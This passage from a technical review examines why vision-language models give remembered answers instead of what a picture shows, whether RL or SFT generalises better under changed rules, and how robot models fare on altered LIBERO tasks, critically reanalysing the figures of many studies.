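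Poor counters often miss by one, though, so random guessing isn't the fairest comparison. If a model overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog, it will answer "four" without using any stored knowledge. Alzahrani and colleagues' comparison of added and removed parts helps to rule this out. If models gave canonical answers because they overlooked parts, those answers would be common when a picture had an extra leg and rare when a leg was missing. Instead, the bias rate was higher for missing parts (64–67%) than for added ones (22–36%). A model that answers "four" for a three-legged dog is reporting a leg that isn't there, which a default answer explains much better than careless counting does.

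Counting ability still affects the results. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall in this way, presumably because the models could answer without counting.

Results also varied greatly by subject. Models got 20% of the altered bugs right and gave the canonical answer for 73%, while they got 82% of the altered houses right and gave the canonical answer for only 9%. One reason may be that insects always have six legs, whereas the number of chimneys on a cottage varies, so there is less of a standard answer for houses. But insect legs are also harder to count because they are thin and numerous.

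### Blurring, warnings and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to rely more on the picture. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the subject in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the usual number. The other changes helped a little:

| Change | Correct answers | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|
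| Blurring everything except the counted parts | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning before answering (four open models) | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |

The warning also told models to count only what they saw, yet their average accuracy was still only 53.8%.

Vo and colleagues gave a much stronger hint. They showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a four-legged and a five-legged animal with the correct labels, then said that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. However, 68 of the 91 test animals had five legs, so a model that always copied "five" from the example would have scored 75%. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability to count.

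The hint affected o4-mini differently. Its bias rate fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy only rose from 0.2% to 8.3%. Nearly 80% of its answers were now neither the correct number nor the usual one.

As reasoning got longer, accuracy on VLMBias rose to about 40% and then declined, while the bias rate kept falling. The decline doesn't show that extra reasoning caused mistakes, because the models determined how long they reasoned and may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them.

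### Image tools and newer models

A model that can crop and enlarge a picture should be less likely to overlook a leg. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini these tools, but it used them for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1% on the largest version of the pictures. When it used them, it was right 52% of the time, though it may have used them on easier pictures. The tools helped little with animals, where it was right 8% of the time.

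Training a model to point at objects helped far more. Moondream-2B, a very small model, can return the location of each object it finds. Vo and colleagues counted these locations to get the answer, so the model couldn't state a remembered number. It got 74% of the altered animals right, compared with 2% for the five leading models. Molmo-72B got 90% right when it pointed. The extra legs are therefore clear enough for a model to count. Pointing doesn't always work, though, since Moondream-2B got none of the patterned grids right.

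GPT-5 scored 30.7% on VLMBias, well above the earlier models. It scored 84.7% on chess pieces, which accounted for most of the improvement, and 4.8% on animals.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested whether eight models did better when someone else cropped or enlarged the altered part of each picture for them. Crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and enlargements raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, from about 47% in both cases. Most of the open models didn't benefit. On counting questions, enlargements lowered average accuracy across the eight models by 3.1 points. The test was harsher than VLMBias because the prompts reminded models of the usual fact before asking about the picture.

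None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 with both reasoning and image tools switched on, so the low scores on VLMBias are a poor guide to the best current models. CounterCount tested the newest models, but it switched reasoning off for its main results and tested reasoning only on open models. *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025), an informal test, reported four correct answers out of four on simple drawings, including a cat with six legs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that was right half the time would get all four right about 6% of the time, and the cat drawing had the words "Count carefully!" written on it.

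### What the models' internal activations contain

A model might fail to count legs because it never detects them, or because it detects them but doesn't use the information. Researchers can investigate this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to see what information they contain. Vo and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to tell pictures of four-legged mammals from pictures of five-legged ones, and did the same for pictures of four and five rectangles.

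| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the output of the visual part | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language part | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language part | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model itself | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe on its last layer could usually distinguish them from four-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the visual part detects the extra leg and the language part overrides this information with memorised knowledge.

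The rectangles make this explanation less convincing. A picture of rectangles has no usual number to fall back on, but the model still did only moderately better than guessing, while the probes were almost perfect. Much of the failure may therefore come from a general difficulty in turning what the visual part detects into a number.

The probe also had an advantage over the model, because it trained on about 5,600 pictures labelled for this distinction. If an AI image editor added the fifth legs, as it did for the main test, the probe may have learned to detect traces of the editing. The model is tiny by current standards, so these results may not apply to larger ones.

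Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much the models' attention heads drew on the counted parts of each picture. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, it gave those parts 35% more attention than when it answered incorrectly. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 20%. This could simply mean that some pictures were easier, so the researchers also intervened. If *z* is the score that a component assigns to a piece of the image, its attention weight is proportional to exp(*z*). Adding log α to the score gives

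exp(*z* + log α) = α × exp(*z*),

so α = 3 triples the weight before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. The researchers doubled or tripled the weights on the counted parts in 5–10% of the attention heads, and in some versions also blocked attention to the rest of the picture.

The intervention raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models and lowered the bias rate by 4.0 points. It added no new information, so the models must have had some useful evidence they weren't using. But the accuracy gain amounts to only about 18 of the 554 pictures, and the researchers chose the best of twelve settings for each model, which inflates it. They describe the result as an upper bound. Too little attention to the right place seems to explain only a small part of the failure.

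### When the picture overrides the fact

With colours and sizes, the image often overrides what the model has learned instead. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a dataset that includes pictures of blue strawberries and flies larger than strawberries, and tested three open models with two kinds of question about each altered picture. Asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right 82–84% of the time. Asked "What color are most strawberries?", they were right only 38–47% of the time, compared with 84–87% when the strawberry in the picture was red. The visible colour interfered with the remembered one, as Lietzow and colleagues also found.

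Golovanevsky and colleagues then worked out what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. When they asked LLaVA-Next what colour most strawberries are, the colour learned in training became more likely in the middle and later layers, but the colour in the image often overtook it near the end.

They could also push the answer in either direction, using a method called steering. For each layer, they calculated

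*v* = average activation for "this" questions − average activation for "most" questions,

with the altered picture present in both cases. Adding *v* in some of the later layers switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the remembered fact to the picture. Subtracting it switched about 53% and 42% in the opposite direction. Both answers were therefore often available inside the model, and a fairly simple change determined which one it gave.

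This doesn't show that a correct leg count is also available, because the researchers didn't test counting. But a colour is easier to see than an extra leg, so if models gave more weight to the more reliable source, we would expect their answers to match the picture more often for colours than for leg counts.

### Is it a mistake to rely on prior knowledge?

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that models recognise the subject and recall the usual number without looking closely enough at the image. They compare this to the fast, automatic human thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

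The main defence of the models starts from a standard view of human vision. A picture alone doesn't determine what is in the world, so anyone who interprets it has to combine it with a prior, meaning an expectation from before they saw it. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) states this as Bayes' rule, where *W* is a possible state of the world and *I* is the image:

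P(*W* | *I*) = P(*I* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*I*)

Suppose that one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs. Suppose also that a model's first impression is "five" for 90% of five-legged dogs and for 1% of four-legged ones (all three numbers are invented). If its first impression of a new picture is "five", the odds that the dog really has five legs are about

(1 / 10,000) × (0.90 / 0.01) = 0.009,

or less than 1%. "Four" is the better answer, and in ordinary use it will nearly always be right. In a test where every dog has five legs, the same policy scores zero. On this view the test measures how much weight the model gives to its prior, and a low score doesn't show that the model can't count.

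People also rely more on expectations when they can't see well. Vo and colleagues showed volunteers the altered animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, the volunteers counted correctly 50% of the time and gave the canonical answer 34% of the time. At 2 seconds, these figures were 94% and 5%.

Some evidence suggests that models do the same. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models on objects in the wrong colour and gradually weakened that colour. In five of the six, the object's usual colour had more influence as the visual evidence became weaker. This supports the idea that models weigh visual evidence against prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that they do so well. The researchers had also calculated what an ideal reasoner with each model's expectations would answer, but they dropped the comparison because the calculation failed a calibration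 check. The title of *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) suggests a similarly mixed conclusion.

The warning in CounterCount is a problem for this defence. Suppose the warning leads a model to expect one altered picture in ten. With the same first impression as before, the odds of five legs become

(1 / 9) × (0.90 / 0.01) = 10,

so "five" is now about 91% likely. A model that saw the legs this clearly and weighed the evidence sensibly should have switched on most of the pictures, but the warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

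A defender could explain the small effect of the warning by saying that the first impression is much less reliable, but couldn't then also claim that the model counts well. If the first impression is "five" for 60% of five-legged dogs and 30% of four-legged ones, the odds of five legs after the warning are only 0.22, so "four" is still the better answer. But a model that sees legs this poorly lacks part of the skill.

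The model might also fail because it takes "How many legs does this animal have?" to be about the species. Vo and colleagues tried the wording "Count the legs of this animal" as well, but across all the subjects, the more direct wording raised average accuracy only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Misunderstanding the question therefore can't explain much of the failure.

Models also fall back on what is familiar when the picture is ordinary. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models on pictures of finished board games, asking who had won or lost. The prompt gave either the usual rule or its reverse, for example that the player with three in a row loses. Average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rule and 52.5% under the reversed one, where guessing would score 50%. When made-up words replaced "winner" and "loser", the scores were 65.4% and 63.1%. The boards were the same throughout, so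 unusual pictures can't explain the lower accuracy under the reversed rule.

### Separating a strong prior from poor counting

Vo and colleagues' yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", offer a rough way to separate the two. The models correctly said no to 25% of the altered pictures and never said no to an ordinary one. A model that ignored the changed feature would say yes to both, so these models must have noticed some of the changes.

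Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how strongly they lean towards one answer. The usual measure of the first is

*d*′ = *z*(share of altered pictures rejected) − *z*(share of ordinary pictures rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The formula doesn't work with a share of exactly zero, so suppose that the models would reject 1% of ordinary pictures in a larger sample. Then *d*′ = −0.67 − (−2.33) = 1.66. A model with this sensitivity and no leaning either way would classify about 80% of both kinds of picture correctly, even though these models caught only 25% of the altered ones.

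The 80% result depends heavily on the assumed 1%. It would be 69% if the true figure were 5%, and 89% if the true figure were 0.1%. This is a good reason to test far more than 66 ordinary pictures. The calculation also combines seven very different subjects, so it is only an illustration.

A better experiment would mix ordinary and altered pictures and vary the share of altered ones from 1% to 99%, telling the model the share each time. It would also include unfamiliar objects with the same kind of parts, such as an invented machine with four or five legs. The competing explanations predict different results:

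| Explanation | When most pictures are altered | On unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Good counting with a strong prior | Correct answers replace canonical ones | Counts well |
| Recall without looking | Canonical answers continue | May count well |
| Poor counting | Other errors replace canonical answers | Counts badly |

Existing results suggest that the explanation differs between models. When a hint made o4-mini abandon the canonical answer, it mostly made other errors instead, which is consistent with poor counting. The large Qwen model improved when given Wang and colleagues' worked examples, which fits the first explanation better.

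## Training a model on known data and changing the rules

Researchers can train an open model further on a task of their own and then change one of the rules. This avoids much of the uncertainty about what the model has seen, because they chose the examples and know it didn't practise the new rule in that training.

Researchers who train an open model on one rule and test it on another still don't know what the model learned earlier, because its pretraining data, a huge collection of text and images, may well include the new rule. It therefore helps to test the model under the new rule both before and after the extra training. If its score rises, practising the old rule helped with the new one, and if it falls, the practice damaged something the model could already do.

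### Card hands and street directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used this design to compare SFT (imitating given answers) with RL (learning from rewards). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version.

In the card game, the model sees four cards and has to make 24, using each card's number exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt states the rule each time. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, for example, the solutions are

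- king = 10: (3 × 10 − 6) × 1 = 24
- king = 13: (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

A model that has memorised the first solution will give a formula that the new rule doesn't allow.

In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through street-view photographs. During training it chooses among eight compass directions when it turns. In the test it has to answer "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" instead.

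Chu and colleagues also ran tests that changed the pictures but kept the rules. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in cities around the world. SFT and RL started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal amounts of computation.

| Change in the test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
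| New card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Left and right, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Left and right, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red suits, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL raised the score in all six tests and SFT lowered it, which is the basis for the word "generalizes" in the paper's title. But after RL, the model still failed about six out of seven hands under the new card values, so the word describes the direction of the change better than the model's final performance.

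The left-and-right scores measure accuracy on single steps. A model that gets each step right 45% of the time would complete about 0.03% of ten-step routes (0.45¹⁰). Chu and colleagues report that neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes with images.

The result for other cities is more impressive, although it comes from only 18 routes. The percentages correspond to 3 completed routes before training, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. The gain of 11 routes after RL is unlikely to be luck, but the loss of one route after SFT is almost no evidence of an effect.

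The navigation instructions also make the new rule easier to follow than it sounds. A typical one is to turn right to face northwest, which contains both the old answer (northwest) and the new one (right). Chu and colleagues show an overtrained model answering "northwest" to this instruction, although the prompt allowed only left and right. It's remarkable that SFT made a model so bad at picking the other word from a sentence. Because a model can copy the new answer from the instruction, RL's 91.8% on the text version is weak evidence that the model understands space.

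### Was the comparison fair?

With image cards, SFT did poorly even under the rule it was trained on. Chu and colleagues tried various learning rates and ways of freezing parts of the model, but no run scored much above 30%. The model also got worse at recognising the cards. The researchers suggest that SFT fitted the reasoning part of each answer and neglected the much shorter part that names the cards, but RL specifically penalised misreading a card. SFT's low score under the new values therefore reflects poor card reading as well as any memorisation of the old values.

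RL training also used the same format as the test. The model could make up to five attempts at a hand, with a message after each mistake, and a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The main SFT examples showed a single correct answer. In the text version, RL improved performance under the new values by only 0.5 percentage points when the model had one attempt, compared with 6.0 when it had ten, so some of what the model learned from RL was probably how to use extra attempts.

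Chu and colleagues checked part of this by using SFT on examples that included mistakes and correction messages. The model's score under the new values still fell, and they attributed the memorisation to "the fundamental nature of SFT training". *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites the same result as evidence that the cause is the training objective rather than data quality. However, although the mistakes varied, J, Q and K counted as 10 in all the added examples, so the check can't show how a model would perform after SFT on examples in which the rule itself varies.

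The prompts may also have been faulty. In the new-rule prompts that Chu and colleagues print, one line sets J, Q and K to 11, 12 and 13, but a later line about the answer format still sets them to 10. If the actual test prompts contained the same error, a model that used 10 was following one of two contradictory instructions.

### The fake environment

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind OODBench) asked whether SFT had really destroyed the skill. They worked only with text, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained models on the commands up, down, left and right, then renamed the commands in the test prompt, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

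SFT failed here as well. Scores under the new names usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment", which states the new rule in the prompt but scores answers by the old one. A model that has lost the ability to play will fail both the real test and the fake one, while a model that plays well but ignores the changed instruction will fail only the real one.

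These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban:

| Training | Old names | New names | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, same prompt throughout | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts and worked reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 55–76% | 0% |

After ordinary SFT, the model still solved 93% of the puzzles in the fake environment, so it could play but was using the old commands. Llama-3.1-8B did the same with cards, scoring 71% under the trained rule, 0% when J, Q and K counted as 5, and 68% in the fake environment. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, scoring 23% when the face cards counted as 5 and 1% in the fake environment, so sticking to the old values can't explain its failures.

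Lin and colleagues blame the fixed prompt. Every training example listed the same commands, so the list never helped to predict the answer, and the model learned during SFT to ignore it. They solved this by giving the four moves new random names in each example. The model then had to look up the names in the prompt, and it did so even when the test used numbers and symbols as names.

Varied prompts were not enough for the card values that Chu and colleagues had used. Again for Qwen2.5-7B:

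| Training | J, Q, K = 10 (trained) | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, same prompt throughout | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 93% | 80% | 80% |

When the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, the model has to follow a new instruction and also do arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in its training hands. Counting the face cards as 5 changes only the instruction, because 5 is already an ordinary card. Training on varied prompts got the model to follow the new instruction, but it needed examples with the reasoning written out to handle the new numbers.

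RL also reached 80% in this test, so the 15% that Chu and colleagues reported for text cards isn't a general limit of RL. Lin and colleagues used different models and ran a short round of SFT on worked reasoning before the RL. Their prompt template also filled in the same card values in both places, so the contradiction in the printed prompts can't be the whole cause of SFT's failure.

They conclude that SFT can match RL if the data are good enough. Their data weaken this a little, because the worked reasoning came from the correct answers of a model that they had first trained by RL on the same tasks. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a general method, but not that RL was unnecessary for finding it. The study also covers only two tasks and two models, and does not directly address images. Marking the image version of the navigation task by the old compass directions would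 be easy and would show how much of SFT's 2.5% comes from ignoring the instruction.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that poor generalisation after SFT may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent inability to generalise.

### Learning from examples that are too hard

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose another explanation for RL's advantage in vision-language models. In the RL method they studied, the model answers each training question eight times, and the update for each answer depends on how its reward *r* compares with the others:

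advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from that question. For a model with a chance *p* of answering correctly, the probability of a useful mixture is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸,

which is 99% at *p* = 0.5 but only 8% at *p* = 0.01 or 0.99. RL therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty. SFT learns from all of them, including those the model can't yet answer.

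To test this, Lu and colleagues ran SFT separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard examples. After training on hard photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 7.1 percentage points on new photographs of the same kind but lost 14.1 points on drawings and other artistic renditions. After training on medium examples, it improved by the same amount on photographs and by 1.4 points on renditions.

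They then removed only the hard examples and compared the methods on four out-of-distribution test sets, two for naming objects and two for locating them. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before | SFT | RL | SFT without hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.7% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.1% | 57.6% | 59.5% | 61.1% |

(The paper gives 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.1%.)

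SFT without the hard examples beat RL, which supports the idea that the choice of examples matters. Compared with the 7B model's score before training, RL raised it by only 0.4 points and ordinary SFT lowered it by 1.5, so most of RL's advantage over ordinary SFT came from SFT's drop. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises many such comparisons for testing whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

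Hard examples may do harm because a model that can't work out an answer has to memorise it. Some may have wrong or ambiguous labels, and Lu and colleagues suggest that fitting these is part of the problem. Their tests changed the pictures' style and the descriptions' wording but not the rules, so difficulty may not explain the results with cards and directions, which a fixed prompt seems to explain better.

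### Finding a path on larger maps

Researchers can also test a model on harder cases of the task it was trained on. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by SFT to find a path across a grid without falling into a lake. The 1,000 training maps ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares. The hardest size test used maps up to 10 × 10, with the goal farther from the start than in any training map. The researchers presented the maps as either pictures or text.

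| Map given as | Reasoning in the training examples | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, distant goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | None | 74% | 1% |
| Picture | Description of each move | 80% | 3% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Description of each move | 91% | 9% |
| Coordinates | Description and updated coordinates | 95% | 83% |

Models given text did better than models given pictures, but the gap between 83% for the best text model and 3% for pictures exaggerates the difference. The best text model was also trained to write out the updated map after every move, and the picture models were not. With the same kind of reasoning, text scored 9% and pictures 3%, so most of the best model's success on distant goals came from keeping track of the map in writing. On larger maps with no minimum distance to the goal, the gap was wider, at 59% for text and 29% for pictures. Text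 probably helps because coordinates give the exact positions that a model would otherwise have to find in the picture.

The size of the picture doesn't explain the failure either. When Neuhaus and colleagues placed all the small training maps inside 10 × 10 grids, the picture models still solved at most 1% of the maps with distant goals.

More varied training data helped even without more maps. Training on every shortest path for each of the same 1,000 maps, instead of just one, raised the best text model's score from 83% to 91% on larger maps with distant goals, and from 55% to 85% in the version with 10 × 10 grids throughout.

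Despite these scores, results on maps that need detours suggest that the training did not teach a general method for finding paths. One model had learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that would solve every map if carried out correctly. The model solved 89% of larger maps overall, but only 48% of those where the shortest path needed three directions, 17% where it needed all four, and 1% where it had eight turns. Winding paths need longer searches, with more chances for error, but the model had probably also learned a narrower procedure that suited the mostly direct paths in its training data. Training it on another 1,000 maps that needed all four directions raised its score on such maps from 17% to 55%.

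The study also shows why the score before training matters. Qwen3.5-2B, a newer and smaller model, solved 78% of the larger maps with distant goals before training on any of these maps, and 50% after SFT with descriptions and coordinates. An evaluator who saw only the second score might credit the training with a skill that it had damaged.

### Leaving a concept out of joint training

Developers often build a VLM by joining a vision model to a language model and training the combination on pictures with text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to a concept that both models have already learned but that never appears in the joint training. For instance, the vision model may recognise zebras and the language model may have learned a good deal about them, but the joint training includes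 no captioned pictures of zebras.

Researchers removed a few simple concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the joint training data. Their vision models, trained only on labelled photographs without captions, could already recognise all of these concepts.

| Joined model | Detected, concepts left out | Detected, full data |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small model that matches pictures and text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
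| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

A captioning model was counted as detecting a concept only if it used the word for it. LLaVA described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which counted as a failure although it is a fair description. It also described an umbrella as a colourful kite, which is a real mistake. The scores therefore don't distinguish between failing to recognise something and failing to name it.

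Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure through the way the two parts represent concepts. Suppose the vision model represents a zebra roughly as the sum of a horse and stripes:

*v*(zebra) = *v*(horse) + *v*(stripes)

The simplest connection between the two parts is a linear map *T*, which preserves sums. If it has learned to turn pictures of horses and stripes into the language model's vectors *w* for those words, it will turn a zebra into

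*T*(*v*(zebra)) = *w*(horse) + *w*(stripes).

The language model reads this as "zebra" only if its own vector for zebra is the same sum. Such relations often don't carry over. In a test with analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for text models but less than 45% for vision models.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove the mismatch, because pictures and text contain different information. Even if that's true, large VLMs may not keep failing in this way, because their joint training covers far more concepts. LLaVA also did much better than the small models on concepts left out of joint training. Gideoni and colleagues found that LLaVA models with better-matched parts did better on tests such as VLMBias, but this is a correlation, and they haven't shown that improving the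 match reduces the failures.

### Does broader training data teach a general rule?

Most of these researchers would agree that variety in the training data helps, but they disagree about why. More varied data may cover more cases, so that a new example is more likely to resemble one the model has seen. Or variety may make memorised patterns fail during training, so that the model has to learn a rule that also works on cases unlike any it has seen.

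The missing concepts are good evidence for the first view. LLaVA was trained on a vast number of other objects paired with their names but still couldn't name most of the pizzas and umbrellas. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) reports a similar result for text models that learn from a stronger model's feedback on their own attempts. When trained on one question, the model encountered 71.5% of the situations that the full data reached. With sixteen questions, it encountered 98.9% and was as accurate as when trained on everything. Extra questions helped only if they led to new situations.

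*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) states a version of this view as a theorem. In a simplified model with *K* ways of solving a problem, RL generalises to any new mixture of them, while the guarantee for SFT covers only methods that make up at least 1/log *K* of the training examples. The shares add up to 1, so at most log *K* methods can be that common. With *K* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the limit is six methods, though the theorem concerns large *K* and the exact number means little. On this account, more varied training data helps SFT with the individual methods it demonstrates.

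Experiments with small transformers support the second view. For simple tasks, researchers can calculate what a pure memoriser and a model with the general rule would each predict, then compare the transformer's predictions with both. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers move from the memoriser's predictions to the general model's as the number of different training tasks grows. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is a direction on a sphere, and training uses only directions within a certain angle of one pole. Once that angle passed about 120°, the models also handled unseen directions near the opposite pole. Adding layers didn't change this threshold. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also shows models generalising to regions that had zero probability in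 training.

Success in a region that still had no training data suggests that variety in the data can do more than fill gaps. But these tasks have a simple mathematical structure that pizzas and umbrellas lack, so the results don't show that variety usually has this effect.

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that broader data can change a model's method. The researchers trained a small transformer to read a list of coloured shapes, each linked to an item, and say which item went with a given colour. After training on text lists of up to eight shapes, it was 37.2% accurate on longer lists. They then trained it on versions with pictures of the shapes, still with no more than eight, before adding text back to the training data. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

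Swapping internal activations between pairs of inputs showed that the first model looked up items by their position in the list. After training with pictures, the model matched items by content instead, because position doesn't help when a shape can appear anywhere in a picture. Matching by content also suits longer lists.

Part of the gain can be explained more simply by practice with longer inputs, since pictures take up many more positions in the input than words do. When Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless filler into the text instead of using pictures, accuracy rose to 57.5%, a gain of 20 of the 32 points. The remaining 12 points are better evidence for the change of method.

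In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained nine image and video generators on 250 kinds of visual puzzle and tested them on 50 other kinds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.40 on new examples of the trained kinds and by 0.18 on the kinds left out. They argue that adding new kinds of puzzle matters more than adding examples of each kind. But their new puzzles are also harder and more detailed than those in an earlier collection, so variety isn't the only difference between the two collections.

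When a model already had this broad training, its score on the left-out puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.328 with SFT and to 0.377 with RL. RL still did better, but SFT no longer made the model worse on tasks it hadn't practised.

The two views may each be right about different features of a task. Varying the names of the commands taught Qwen to look up names it had never seen, which goes beyond covering more cases. But it also lowered the model's score on Sokoban puzzles with a larger grid and a second box from 19% to 9%. Varying the card values up to 10 barely improved results on hands with 11, 12 and 13. Variety seems to teach a model to handle the feature that varies, but not necessarily other features.

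A model can sometimes apply a new rule without more varied training. With worked reasoning, Qwen solved 86% of the hands in which face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, although every training example had counted them as 10. Its pretraining data surely included those numbers, and writing out the steps probably let it use arithmetic it had already learned.

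## Changing the goal or the scene for robot models

Evaluators can also test robot models against known training data. In its last stage of training, a vision-language-action model (VLA) usually learns to imitate recorded demonstrations, many of which are public. Evaluators can check which movements the demonstrations include, then move an object or ask for a different one and see whether the arm does anything new.

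### What LIBERO measures

The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). They built it to study how a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, and people recorded 50 demonstrations of each by steering the arm. Developers of VLAs mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten:

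- Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by where they stand.
- Object: put a named item, such as milk or ketchup, in a basket.
- Goal: do one of ten different jobs in the same scene, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove.
- Long: do a job with several steps.

VLA developers typically train models on demonstrations of these tasks and then test them on the same tasks. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the instructions, objects, surroundings and goals are identical in training and testing. Only the starting positions differ, and the differences are hard to see. If a milk carton stood in nearly the same spot in all 50 demonstrations, it will stand there again in the test, so an arm that repeats the recorded path can pick it up even if the model hasn't located it.

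Scores on LIBERO are now close to the maximum. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports a model that completed 1,967 of 2,000 test runs (98.35%), compared with 96.85% for π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence. *APT* (2026), which presents another VLA, acknowledges that LIBERO mainly measures success on familiar tasks. A model could score this high through skill or by replaying memorised movements.

### Moved objects and new goals

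Zhou and colleagues changed the LIBERO tasks in five ways and ran three VLAs 50 times on each task. The models were π0.5, its predecessor π0, and the open model OpenVLA. The new tasks used only objects and actions that appear in the training data. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates were:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Look of the objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
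| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Positions of the objects | 0% | under 1% | 21% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | under 1% |

The collapse to 0.0% reported in the paper's abstract does not apply to every model or every change. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0.0% when the objects moved or the task changed, and π0's fell almost to zero. New wording or restyled objects made little difference, and π0.5 still had a success rate of 38% in the Goal suite when the objects moved.

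That 38% averages very different results. π0.5 succeeded 88–98% of the time on four of the ten tasks and never on the other six. In the Spatial suite, it scored 98% and 90% on two tasks and at most 12% on the rest. Success must therefore have depended on something about the individual tasks. Some objects may have been moved to places that the model had already learned from other tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this overlap in two of the five tasks they studied in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

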